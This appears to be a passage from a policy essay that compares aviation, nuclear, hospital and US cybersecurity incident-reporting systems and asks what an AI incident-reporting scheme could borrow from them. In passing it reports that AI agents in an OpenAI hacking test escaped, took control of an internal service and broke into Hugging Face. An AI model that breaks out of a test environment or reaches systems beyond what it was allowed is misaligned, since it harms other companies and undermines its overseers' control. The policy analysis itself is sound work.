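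A body that collects AI incident reports could publish which companies had responded to its warnings and what they had changed. If publishing this discouraged companies from reporting, a separate regulator could require them to respond.

Nobody can count the crashes that ASRS may have prevented, so the collision does not show that the system fails to prevent accidents. NASA credits ASRS reports with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions for pilots during critical parts of a flight.

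### What would carry over to AI agents

ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses, as NASA noted in a 2025 filing. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear because it imposes the penalty. An AI developer whose agent breaks into another company also fears losing customers, a loss no regulator can waive.

A company's failure is also harder to call inadvertent. Accascina misheard a radio call, whereas OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after its responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The agents' escape might count as a mistake under the aviation rules, but the decision to restart the tests was deliberate.

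An AI scheme could instead accept reports from individual engineers. An OpenAI engineer who was worried about the alert of 27 June could have told an outside body, even though the on-call staff had let the test continue. However, the engineer would need protection from the employer more than from a regulator, and the company might identify the engineer from details in the report. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. AI could have separate channels for developers' staff, testing companies and customers.

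A waiver is valuable only to someone who might otherwise face a penalty. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace may show up on a controller's radar, and so has good reason to file a report. Justin Flores makes this comparison in a comment on Accascina's article, noting that the public knew nothing about recent AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies a waiver after the incidents of 2026. Independent monitoring would make a waiver in exchange for reporting more attractive to developers, because failing to report would be riskier.

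The exceptions to the immunity would matter greatly for AI. The Hugging Face breach harmed another company, so, like an accident, it would have to be reported and would get no immunity. The messages between agents that OpenAI's staff saw in May would suit a confidential channel. This division is sensible because the victim of a breach may disclose it anyway, while only people inside OpenAI could see the earlier warnings.

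Aircraft are also far more standardised than agents. Every crew approaching runway 12 at Dulles faced the same mountain and could use the same warning. Two companies may run the same AI model with different tools, permissions and memories, so a warning about one company's agent may not apply to the other's. Lessons about shared suppliers, such as the testing company Irregular, should apply more widely.

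Making reports anonymous would also remove more useful information in AI than in aviation. A report of a misheard clearance is still useful without the aircraft's make and model, but a report on an agent may be much less useful without the AI model and version, which could identify the company.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ASRS received more reports about security incidents. Connell writes that these reports were extremely sensitive and needed different methods of analysis, and that NASA proposed a separate system with stronger protections. An AI scheme might need similar protections, such as warning affected companies before it publishes details.

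The independent recipient would be the easiest feature to copy, but Accascina points out that SAFE, the proposed industry exchange that claims to follow the aviation model, has no public institution in NASA's place. The FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached the confidentiality of ASRS. A new AI body would have no such record when it asked for its first reports, so it would have to earn trust.

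## Nuclear plants and hospitals: two voluntary exchanges with different results

American nuclear plants share lessons through a body that the industry owns and runs, without an intermediary agency like NASA. The plants' owners set it up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which they might have avoided if they had learned from an earlier failure at another plant.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An instrument showed water rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The operators apparently took this to mean the reactor had plenty of water, and interfered with the emergency pumps that were refilling it. The mistake did no serious harm because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

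On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators saw the water level rise and cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and the reactor core suffered severe damage. The radiation that escaped had a negligible effect on people's health, but the accident cost at least $1 billion. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, concluded in *The Need for Change* that the core would have survived if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

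Babcock & Wilcox and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated the Davis-Besse event, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send out clear instructions, warning that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. The Kemeny Commission found that an NRC official and an engineer at another utility had raised similar concerns, which did not reach the plants either. The commission called the general problem a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues, but nobody resolved them.

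The NRC held vast amounts of data on how plants were running, but it had no systematic way to look for patterns in it. Somebody needed to pick out the Davis-Besse event, warn every plant with a similar reactor and check that the warning had reached the control room.

### How the nuclear exchange works

The Kemeny Commission wanted stricter regulation, but it also urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

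*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by the congressional watchdog GAO, describes how INPO's staff review what has gone wrong at nuclear plants, judge how serious each event was, and send the industry a report on those that could happen elsewhere. In June 1989, for example, a maintenance crew at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina put a cable in the wrong place while tracing an electrical fault. Two of the reactor's pumps lost power, and the utility had to shut the reactor down. INPO sent out a report on 27 September. The NRC's staff identified the need for a warning only in December, and dropped their own notice when they learned that INPO had already issued one.

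After the accident, an NRC action plan had each plant set up procedures to evaluate operating experience, pass the lessons to its operators and include them in training. INPO also inspects the plants. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes these inspections in detail because the commission thought the oil industry should create something similar.

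At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators deal with simulated emergencies. The plant then had to write down how it would correct any problems. INPO posted lessons for other plants on a private website without naming the plant inspected, and the visiting inspectors could take what they had learned back to their own utilities.

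INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 must immediately explain why, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO names only the plants that received a 1.

Grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, may look at the grades and charges lower premiums for the best sites. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. No law obliges a utility to join INPO, but one that left could lose its insurance, and by 2011 none had left.

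INPO's first major test was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO held more inspections and meetings and sent sterner letters, but the plant's response did not satisfy it. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a restart plan, an INPO panel condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

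More than three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals, and the owner faced losing a running plant only when the NRC stepped in. *Changing Business as Usual* treats the case as the moment when INPO proved its power, but peer pressure seems to have worked partly because the NRC could shut the plant down, which INPO could not do.

### The regulator's part

INPO has no legal authority over its members, but the NRC can issue fines and suspend licences. The NRC also runs its own compulsory reporting system. Its inspection manual refers to two rules, one for immediate notification of an event and one for a fuller report. The public can read the fuller reports.

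The NRC limits how it uses INPO's plant evaluations. By 1990 its resident inspectors had to read INPO's evaluation of their plant and check that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety problem in it. They could not keep a copy or base regulatory action on the evaluation. A plant manager could therefore be fairly frank with INPO's inspectors, but could not use INPO to hide a serious problem from the NRC.

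Two failures in other industries show what can happen when nobody does the regulator's job. In 2004 American financial regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its head called it "fundamentally flawed" in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. Environmental regulators also left the storage of toxic coal ash to a voluntary plan by the electricity industry. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

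The usual explanation for INPO's success comes from *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), in which the political scientist Joseph Rees described a "surprising success of self-regulation" within the industry. The title means that one company's accident could ruin all the others. Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. The accident showed utilities that a badly run plant in another state could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere, which gave each of them a reason to help such a plant improve.

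The industry's record improved, with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns by 2011 than in the 1980s. INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC also changed its rules after the accident, and a utility loses money whenever a reactor stops.

### The price of secrecy

INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public. Its officials told GAO that publication would make staff less candid and utilities defensive. A plant that had to answer publicly for every criticism might aim only to meet the legal minimum, whereas INPO wants plants to exceed it.

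Critics object that the public bears some of the risk but cannot see the evidence. A campaign group, Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for copies of INPO's reports and lost. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) established that the government may withhold commercial information that a company gives it voluntarily and would not normally publish. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 1993.

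Secrecy can also reduce what the regulator publishes. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public notice because INPO had already sent the plants a private one, so people living nearby did not get the warning. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless. The NRC had also cut one type of special inspection in 1982 from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. A voluntary scheme can therefore displace part of a public one even when the law has not changed.

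The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO does not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and that it may go easy on the companies that fund it. Events at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, support the first complaint. By 2002 corrosion there had left only a thin layer of metal to hold in the reactor's cooling water. Lochbaum (2017), a critic of the industry's safety record, writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. By then both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting plants for about two decades. Outsiders can't tell whether INPO missed the problem or saw it and failed to get it fixed, because its evaluations are secret.

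### Hospitals get a voluntary system

Hospitals took a different approach. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 hospital patients a year. ENTtoday (2012), a magazine for ear, nose and throat doctors, credits the report with spurring the patient safety movement.

The report proposed two channels, much like those in aviation. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries to state governments under a common national standard. They would report less serious events voluntarily, and Congress would protect those reports from use in lawsuits.

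Congress enacted only the voluntary half, in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act lets a hospital send its reports and analyses to a "patient safety organization", which studies material from many hospitals and advises them. This material is legally privileged, so a patient who sues the hospital generally cannot obtain it or use it as evidence. The privilege does not cover the patient's ordinary medical records. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart that shows the dose, but not the hospital's later analysis of why the nurse chose it.

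Associations of doctors and hospitals had opposed a national reporting duty, arguing that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would lead staff to hide mistakes. A privilege was much easier for them to accept because it removed a risk and imposed no duty. Congress left compulsory reporting to the states, where it spread slowly. In 2008, 25 states and the District of Columbia had such systems for hospitals, and by 2018 the number of states had risen to 26.

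### How much harm hospitals record

The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much patient harm hospitals' own systems detect. It published the results in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Both studies began with a national sample of patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers searched the patients' medical records for harm caused by their care, and HHS OIG then checked whether the hospitals had recorded the same events.

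| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 780, who left hospital in October 2008 | 770, who left hospital in October 2018 |
| Harm events traced | 293 | 266 |
| Evidence from hospitals | Their incident reports | Their answers to a survey in 2023 |
| What counted as captured | An incident report | An incident report or an entry in another surveillance system |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
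| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

In the later study, hospitals definitely captured 94 of the 266 harm events, or 35%. The title alone may suggest that hospitals now capture half of all harm, but the share would reach about half only if they had also captured every unclear case.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo, says the change since 2012 suggests improvement. That is plausible, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The later study counted more kinds of record, so hospitals could score higher without filing more incident reports. It also relied on hospitals to answer accurately about events almost five years old. The share of Medicare patients harmed by their care was 27% in the first sample and 25% in the second, so patients may not have become much safer.

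Staff mainly stayed silent because they did not think they had anything to report. In the 2012 study, administrators said staff did not consider 61% of all the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. In the later study, hospitals did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Advisory Board (2025), a healthcare research company. Others went unrecorded because the hospital did not normally record events of that kind.

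Some staff may have kept quiet out of fear without telling their administrators why. But if these answers are roughly right, the Patient Safety Act addressed the smaller problem. A legal privilege can reassure a nurse who is afraid to file a report, but it won't lead nurses to report infections they see as ordinary complications.

Recorded events often led to little change. *Tracking Adverse Events* (Levy, 2012) notes that hospitals in the first study investigated 28 of the 40 events staff reported and changed their policies after five.

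Hospitals also failed to make most of the reports required of them. Of the 94 events they captured in the later study, they were required to report 15 to the states or to a federal system for tracking infections, but they reported only 5. State law covered eight of those 15 events, and hospitals reported one. Two of the seven they didn't report had contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 events, but that count excludes reports to patient safety organizations, which the 2005 Act keeps secret even from HHS OIG.

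These numbers are small, and HHS OIG counted an event as unreported if the hospital did not know. Still, they suggest that a legal duty achieves little when nobody checks. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. An outside inspector could have corrected that mistake at the time. In 2012 hospital accreditors said they did not examine incident reporting unless they had already found signs of a problem. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that federal inspectors prioritize holding hospitals accountable for harm, but the recommendation was closed that November without action.

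### Which conditions AI companies meet

Both industries had a voluntary exchange and compulsory reporting rules, so simply having either one cannot explain the different results. The conditions around them were very different. The table also covers AI deployers, which are companies that use agents built by others.

| | Nuclear plants | Hospitals | AI developers | AI deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
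| Number | 26 utilities in about 2010 | Roughly 6,000 | A handful at the frontier | Many thousands |
| Shared fate after an accident | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Outside inspection | INPO every two years; NRC inspectors on site | Seldom covers incident reporting | Mostly by invitation | Rare |
| Consequences of silence | Low grade, higher premiums, action by the NRC | Payment cuts for failing to report some infections; otherwise few | Exposure by a victim or journalist; legal penalties in some places | Few unless the harm becomes public |

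Leading AI developers look more like nuclear utilities than hospitals. They are few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room, and they have the money to pay for expert inspectors, since INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million would be a minor expense for them.

AI developers share one another's fate only in part. A hospital can carry on after a patient dies at another hospital, but the Kemeny Commission warned that public distrust could end nuclear power. A disastrous break-in by one AI developer's agent might likewise bring restrictions on all developers. But the incidents of 2026 were much less serious, and a customer who lost confidence in one developer could go to another. Most nuclear utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they had little to gain from a neighbour's embarrassment. The utilities began to feel like hostages of each other after a serious accident,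 and AI developers may not feel that way until they have an accident much worse than the incidents of 2026.

Competition also makes it harder to copy INPO's inspections. *Changing Business as Usual* quotes an oil industry regulator who feared that companies would refuse to show their confidential technology to inspectors from rival firms. Anthropic would probably object to Google's engineers reading its test records for two weeks. Independent inspectors could do the work, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but they would need regular access and a wider remit. An insurer could make that access a condition of cover without waiting for a new law.

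Deployers are more like hospitals. There are too many of them for peer pressure to work, and most of their failures will be small and scattered. An employee who finds that an agent has emailed the wrong file may blame a bad instruction and send an apology. A promise of confidentiality would not lead to a report, because the employee doesn't realize there has been an incident. A short list of reportable events, with examples, would probably lead to more reports. HHS OIG recommended such a list for hospitals in 2012.

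A scheme for agent incidents would also need reports from sources other than deployers, which could include developers and victims. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

The operator of such a scheme could use HHS OIG's method to estimate how many incidents it misses. Auditors would take a random sample of agent traces from many companies, look for incidents, and ask each company whether it had recorded them. Anthropic's search of its old tests was a limited version of this, but an outside audit would also cover companies that had never thought to look.

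## American cybersecurity: from voluntary sharing to a reporting law

American companies shared information about cyberattacks voluntarily for more than 20 years before Congress passed a law in 2022 creating a general duty to report them. The law followed two very public failures. By November 2026, the duty had still not taken effect.

In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, such as banks, power grids and telephone networks. Private companies own most of this infrastructure, so the directive encouraged each industry to set up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The financial industry opened one in 1999 and others followed, but no law required companies to share anything through them.

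### The 2015 Act

Sharing carried some legal risk. A company that passed on details of an attack might reveal customers' personal data, and competitors who compared notes might face an antitrust complaint. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tried to remove these risks. (People often call it CISA 2015, which is confusing because CISA is also the name of the federal cybersecurity agency.)

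The main protection, in the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" under the Act's rules. An indicator might be the address of a server that attackers use, and a defensive measure might be a filter that blocks it. Under the same section, nobody has a duty to share, or to act on what they receive.

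*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists the other protections: companies are exempt from antitrust liability for sharing information under the Act, and the public cannot obtain that information through federal or state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information from what they share.

The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about an attack, but not over the security failure that allowed it. If hackers steal a retailer's customer data and the retailer tells others which server the hackers used, nobody can sue the retailer for sharing that information, but customers can still sue it for poor security.

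Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. According to the law firm DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the Act expired on 30 September 2025, was restored on 12 November, and lapsed again from 30 January 2026 until 3 February, when the president signed an extension to the end of September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the extension was retroactive to the first expiry. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a further extension to 11 December.

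Hardly anyone opposes the Act itself. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over social media posts. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress for a ten-year extension, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) notes that the House's version of the annual defence bill included this extension but the Senate's did not.

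On 8 December, three days before the Act was due to expire, House members introduced another short extension in a bill to fund the government until 19 March. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending*, expects Paul to lose the chair in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate, which may make a longer renewal easier.

### The government's automated exchange

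The 2015 Act also required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to build a system for exchanging threat information. DHS opened the system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in 2016. Companies can connect their security equipment for free to a government server, which automatically sends them new indicators and can receive theirs.

DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing Beyond* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, shows how unsteady the exchange has been:

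| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The inspector general reported in 2024 that sharing had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Most of the fall came from one federal agency rather than from companies ending their cooperation. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* explains that the agency, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system.

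The recovery in 2024 is just as misleading, because a single cybersecurity platform that joined in March provided 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. If the platform leaves, the total could collapse again.

The number of participants is a better guide to whether organisations find the exchange worthwhile, and it fell by about two-thirds from 2020 to 2024. The inspector general blamed CISA for having no plan to recruit and keep members. CISA also stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation discovered it only through its own research. But the biggest drop, from 304 to 150, came in 2021, before CISA stopped promoting the service.

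Wiley Rein's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* gives other reasons why companies made little use of the Act: they still worried about liability, could share only a narrow range of information, got little back from the government and received too much low-value information. An earlier review by DHS OIG (2022) also found limited progress on quality. Participants whom the inspector general interviewed for the 2025 report found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations the office approached gave feedback, and satisfied ones may have been more likely to respond.

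Even if it worked well, an exchange of this kind would pass on few lessons. A company that receives the address of a malicious server can block it until the attacker moves to another, but doesn't learn how the attacker got in, why the victim's staff missed the signs or what they changed afterwards. An AI developer could receive millions of indicators through AIS without learning that a competitor's test environment had an open internet connection.

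### SolarWinds

In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and roughly a hundred companies.

A security company, FireEye, found the intrusion, not the government. In late 2020 it noticed that somebody had stolen its hacking tools, traced the theft to Orion and made it public that December. No law required FireEye to tell the government. If it had quietly repaired its own systems, the hackers might have stayed inside other organizations' systems for months longer.

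Many in Congress concluded that the country needed a reporting duty. The case for one is good but incomplete. In 2023 the journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that the Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from one of its own Orion servers in May 2020, about six months before FireEye's discovery. The department called in outside investigators, who contacted SolarWinds, but nobody found the cause. The department said it had also notified CISA, so a report had reached the right agency, but it did not lead to a warning. Someone also had to recognise what the report meant, as with the confusing approach clearance that brought down TWA flight 514.

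### Pipelines: from guidelines to a directive in 20 days

Pipeline security is the clearest American example of a voluntary scheme giving way to a binding one after a public failure. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. For about a decade, it published voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipeline companies and offered them optional reviews of their defences.

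On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on its computers. Criminals had got in with a stolen password for an old remote-access account that had no second check on the user's identity. Colonial shut down its pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, and some stations ran dry before the pipeline restarted on 12 May.

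Colonial told the FBI quickly, which helped the Justice Department recover about half of the money, but it did not contact CISA. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told senators that the agency had heard about the attack from the FBI and that he did not think Colonial would have called CISA itself. Other pipeline companies needed to know how the criminals had got in, but CISA, which could have warned them, was relying on the FBI to pass on the news.

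On 27 May, 20 days after the attack, the TSA issued a binding directive. Pipeline companies that the TSA considered critical had to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator available at all times, and compare their practices with the TSA's existing guidelines within 30 days. In July, another directive made specific protections compulsory.

Companies complained that 12 hours was too short, and in 2022 the TSA extended the deadline to 24 hours. The agency had written the first version in the weeks after a disaster without consulting widely on what companies could manage, which is a risk of making rules that quickly.

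The TSA moved quickly because Congress had already given it power to issue emergency security directives without the usual public consultation. It had chosen not to use that power on pipelines until the attack made the voluntary approach politically impossible to defend. In industries where no agency had such a power, Congress had to pass a law, and an agency then had to write a rule.

### What the 2022 Act requires

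President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change from voluntary to compulsory reporting with concerns after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a few weeks before the signing, added to the urgency.

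The Act sets the deadlines but leaves CISA to decide who must report and what counts as a reportable incident. CISA published a proposal in April 2024. According to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), it would cover any organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus certain organisations of any size, such as some hospitals, communications providers and defence contractors.

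The proposal would require these organisations to report any "substantial" incident, meaning one that seriously damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, threatens the safety of operations or disrupts the business. Unauthorised access gained through a supplier, for example via a cloud provider or a compromised software update, would also count. SolarWinds customers would therefore have had to report even if the hackers had done nothing visible.

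A covered organisation must report such an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It must also keep logs and other evidence for two years, much longer than the 30 days for which some AI providers keep their records by default.

Suppose a ransomware gang locks a large hospital's computers on Monday morning and the hospital pays on Tuesday at noon. It must report the payment by noon on Wednesday and the attack by Thursday morning, when its staff may still be restoring patient records. The attack report can therefore include only what the hospital knows by then, and the hospital must update it later.

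The Act gives generous protections to organisations that report. Nobody can obtain a report through a freedom of information request, regulators cannot base enforcement on it, and litigants cannot use it in lawsuits. As with the 2015 Act, these protections do not cover the incident itself, so a patient could still sue the hospital using other evidence.

An organisation that does not report an incident gets much less protection. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it can ask for information, and if it receives no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, a legal order to provide it. The Justice Department can then take the organisation to court. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that answers given under a subpoena lose the protection, and that federal contractors could also lose their government work.

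This resembles the combination of penalty and safe harbour in American aviation, and gives companies a sensible incentive. But the Act sets no fine for failing to report, and CISA has to suspect an incident before it can ask about one, so a company that keeps a break-in secret from everyone risks little.

The two laws compare as follows:

| | 2015 Act | 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any organisation that chooses to | Covered organisations in critical infrastructure |
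| What they provide | Signs of threats, and ways to block them | Substantial incidents and ransom payments |
| When | At any time | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransom payments |
| Who receives it | Companies and government agencies | CISA, which passes reports to other agencies |
| Consequence of silence | None | Subpoena, then court action |
| Status | Temporary, with expiry due on 11 December 2026 | Reporting duty awaits a final rule |

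CISA must also regularly publish anonymised findings from the reports it receives. Companies could learn some lessons from these findings, though their usefulness will depend on how much detail they include.

### The unfinished rule

CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then targets of May and September 2026. By 2024 DHS had met 12 of the 13 requirements that GAO examined, leaving only the final rule. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, apart from particular industries with narrower rules, such as pipelines.

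Much of the argument is about how many organisations the rule should cover. Balonis puts the number at about 316,000, the same as CISA's 2024 estimate. CISA expected the rule to cost about $2.6 billion over 11 years, with industry paying a little more than half. Many organisations that commented on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and less work.

Supporters of a wide scope argue that the government cannot recognise a campaign if it hears from only some of the victims. Hackers may break into a small supplier to reach a large customer, and a gang may try a new method on several smaller targets first. If only the largest companies report, CISA may not learn of the method until it has worked on a power company.

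Critics reply that even useful reports take time from the people trying to stop an attack, who also understand it best. CISA might also receive more reports than it can read, now that it has fewer staff. NASA's experience with pilots' reports suggests that this danger is real, since it now issues about one alert for every 250 reports.

The other main dispute is over duplicate reporting. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, notes that one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. An electricity company might have an hour to report under grid reliability rules, 72 hours under the 2022 Act, and four business days to tell investors once it decides the incident is material. In 2023 DHS counted 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies. About 72,000 defence contractors on CISA's list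 already report to the Pentagon.

The Act partly addresses duplicate reporting. A company need not report to CISA if it must give another agency substantially similar information in a similar time and the two agencies have agreed to share it. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the revised text is not public, so nobody outside government can tell how much CISA has changed it.

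The complaint about duplicate reports is stronger than the one about scope. A second form about the same incident gives the government no new information, and agencies could avoid the duplication by sharing one report. Narrowing the scope would deprive CISA of information it cannot get any other way.

### State breach laws: compulsory from the start

Data breach notification, by contrast, became law without a voluntary scheme coming first. In 2002 intruders gained access to a California payroll database that held personal details of about 265,000 state employees, who did not hear about it for weeks. That year the state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when somebody steals their unencrypted personal data, and it took effect in July 2003. By 2018 every state had a similar law.

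Voluntary notification would have had little chance of working, because a company that tells a million customers about a theft invites lawsuits and bad publicity and gets almost nothing in return. The customers gain a lot, because they can watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit.

States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could measure their effect. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports filed with the Federal Trade Commission across states from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average.

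The estimate relies on consumers' complaints, and a law that makes people more aware of identity theft could lead more of them to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. Much identity theft, such as a relative stealing a bank card, has nothing to do with corporate breaches, so a notification law can't prevent it. A reduction of 6.1% is modest but plausible. Wei and Heim cite a fall of the same order, 10.1%, from rules that made companies notify state attorneys general.

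These laws seem to work by making carelessness expensive and by letting victims protect themselves. Other companies learn very little from them, because a typical letter to customers describes what data the thieves took but not how they got in. A legal duty can therefore reduce harm without creating any shared learning, and an AI law that only required developers to notify victims might do the same.

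### A board that published the lessons

For three years the United States had a body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that investigated major cyber incidents and published its findings. President Biden ordered its creation on 12 May 2021, the day Colonial restarted its pipeline. The board began work in February 2022, with members from government agencies and private companies. Its supporters often compared it to aviation's NTSB, but it could not compel evidence.

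The board's most useful report concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials for email accounts. They read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than most customers had.

In 2024 the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It compared Microsoft's handling of its keys with the practices of other large cloud companies and made recommendations for all of them. Competitors could read the report and check how they stored and replaced their own keys.

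The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. The board assessed both at Microsoft, even though it also depended on the company's cooperation. Its official status probably helped, since Microsoft, a large government supplier, would have found it hard to refuse. Critics worried that some board members worked for Microsoft's competitors, although members with a conflict were expected to stand aside.

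DHS dismissed the board's members in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and it never published a report on them. Its record shows that a body without legal powers can produce good public lessons. But unlike the NTSB, the board was not created by Congress, so an administration could end its work in a day.

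### Voluntary sharing after the new duties

American evidence so far does not support opponents' frequent warning that reporting duties will drive out voluntary cooperation, but it is too early for a proper test. Participation in AIS fell most sharply in 2021, before Congress passed the 2022 Act, and reached its lowest point in 2023, when the Act's reporting duty was still not in force. The pipeline directive was in force, but it applied to only one industry.

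Companies still want the voluntary system. Business groups representing many industries that the new rule would cover asked for ten more years of the 2015 Act. CRS describes the two laws as working in tandem, since sharing under the 2015 Act may prevent an incident and reports under the 2022 Act help explain one that has happened.

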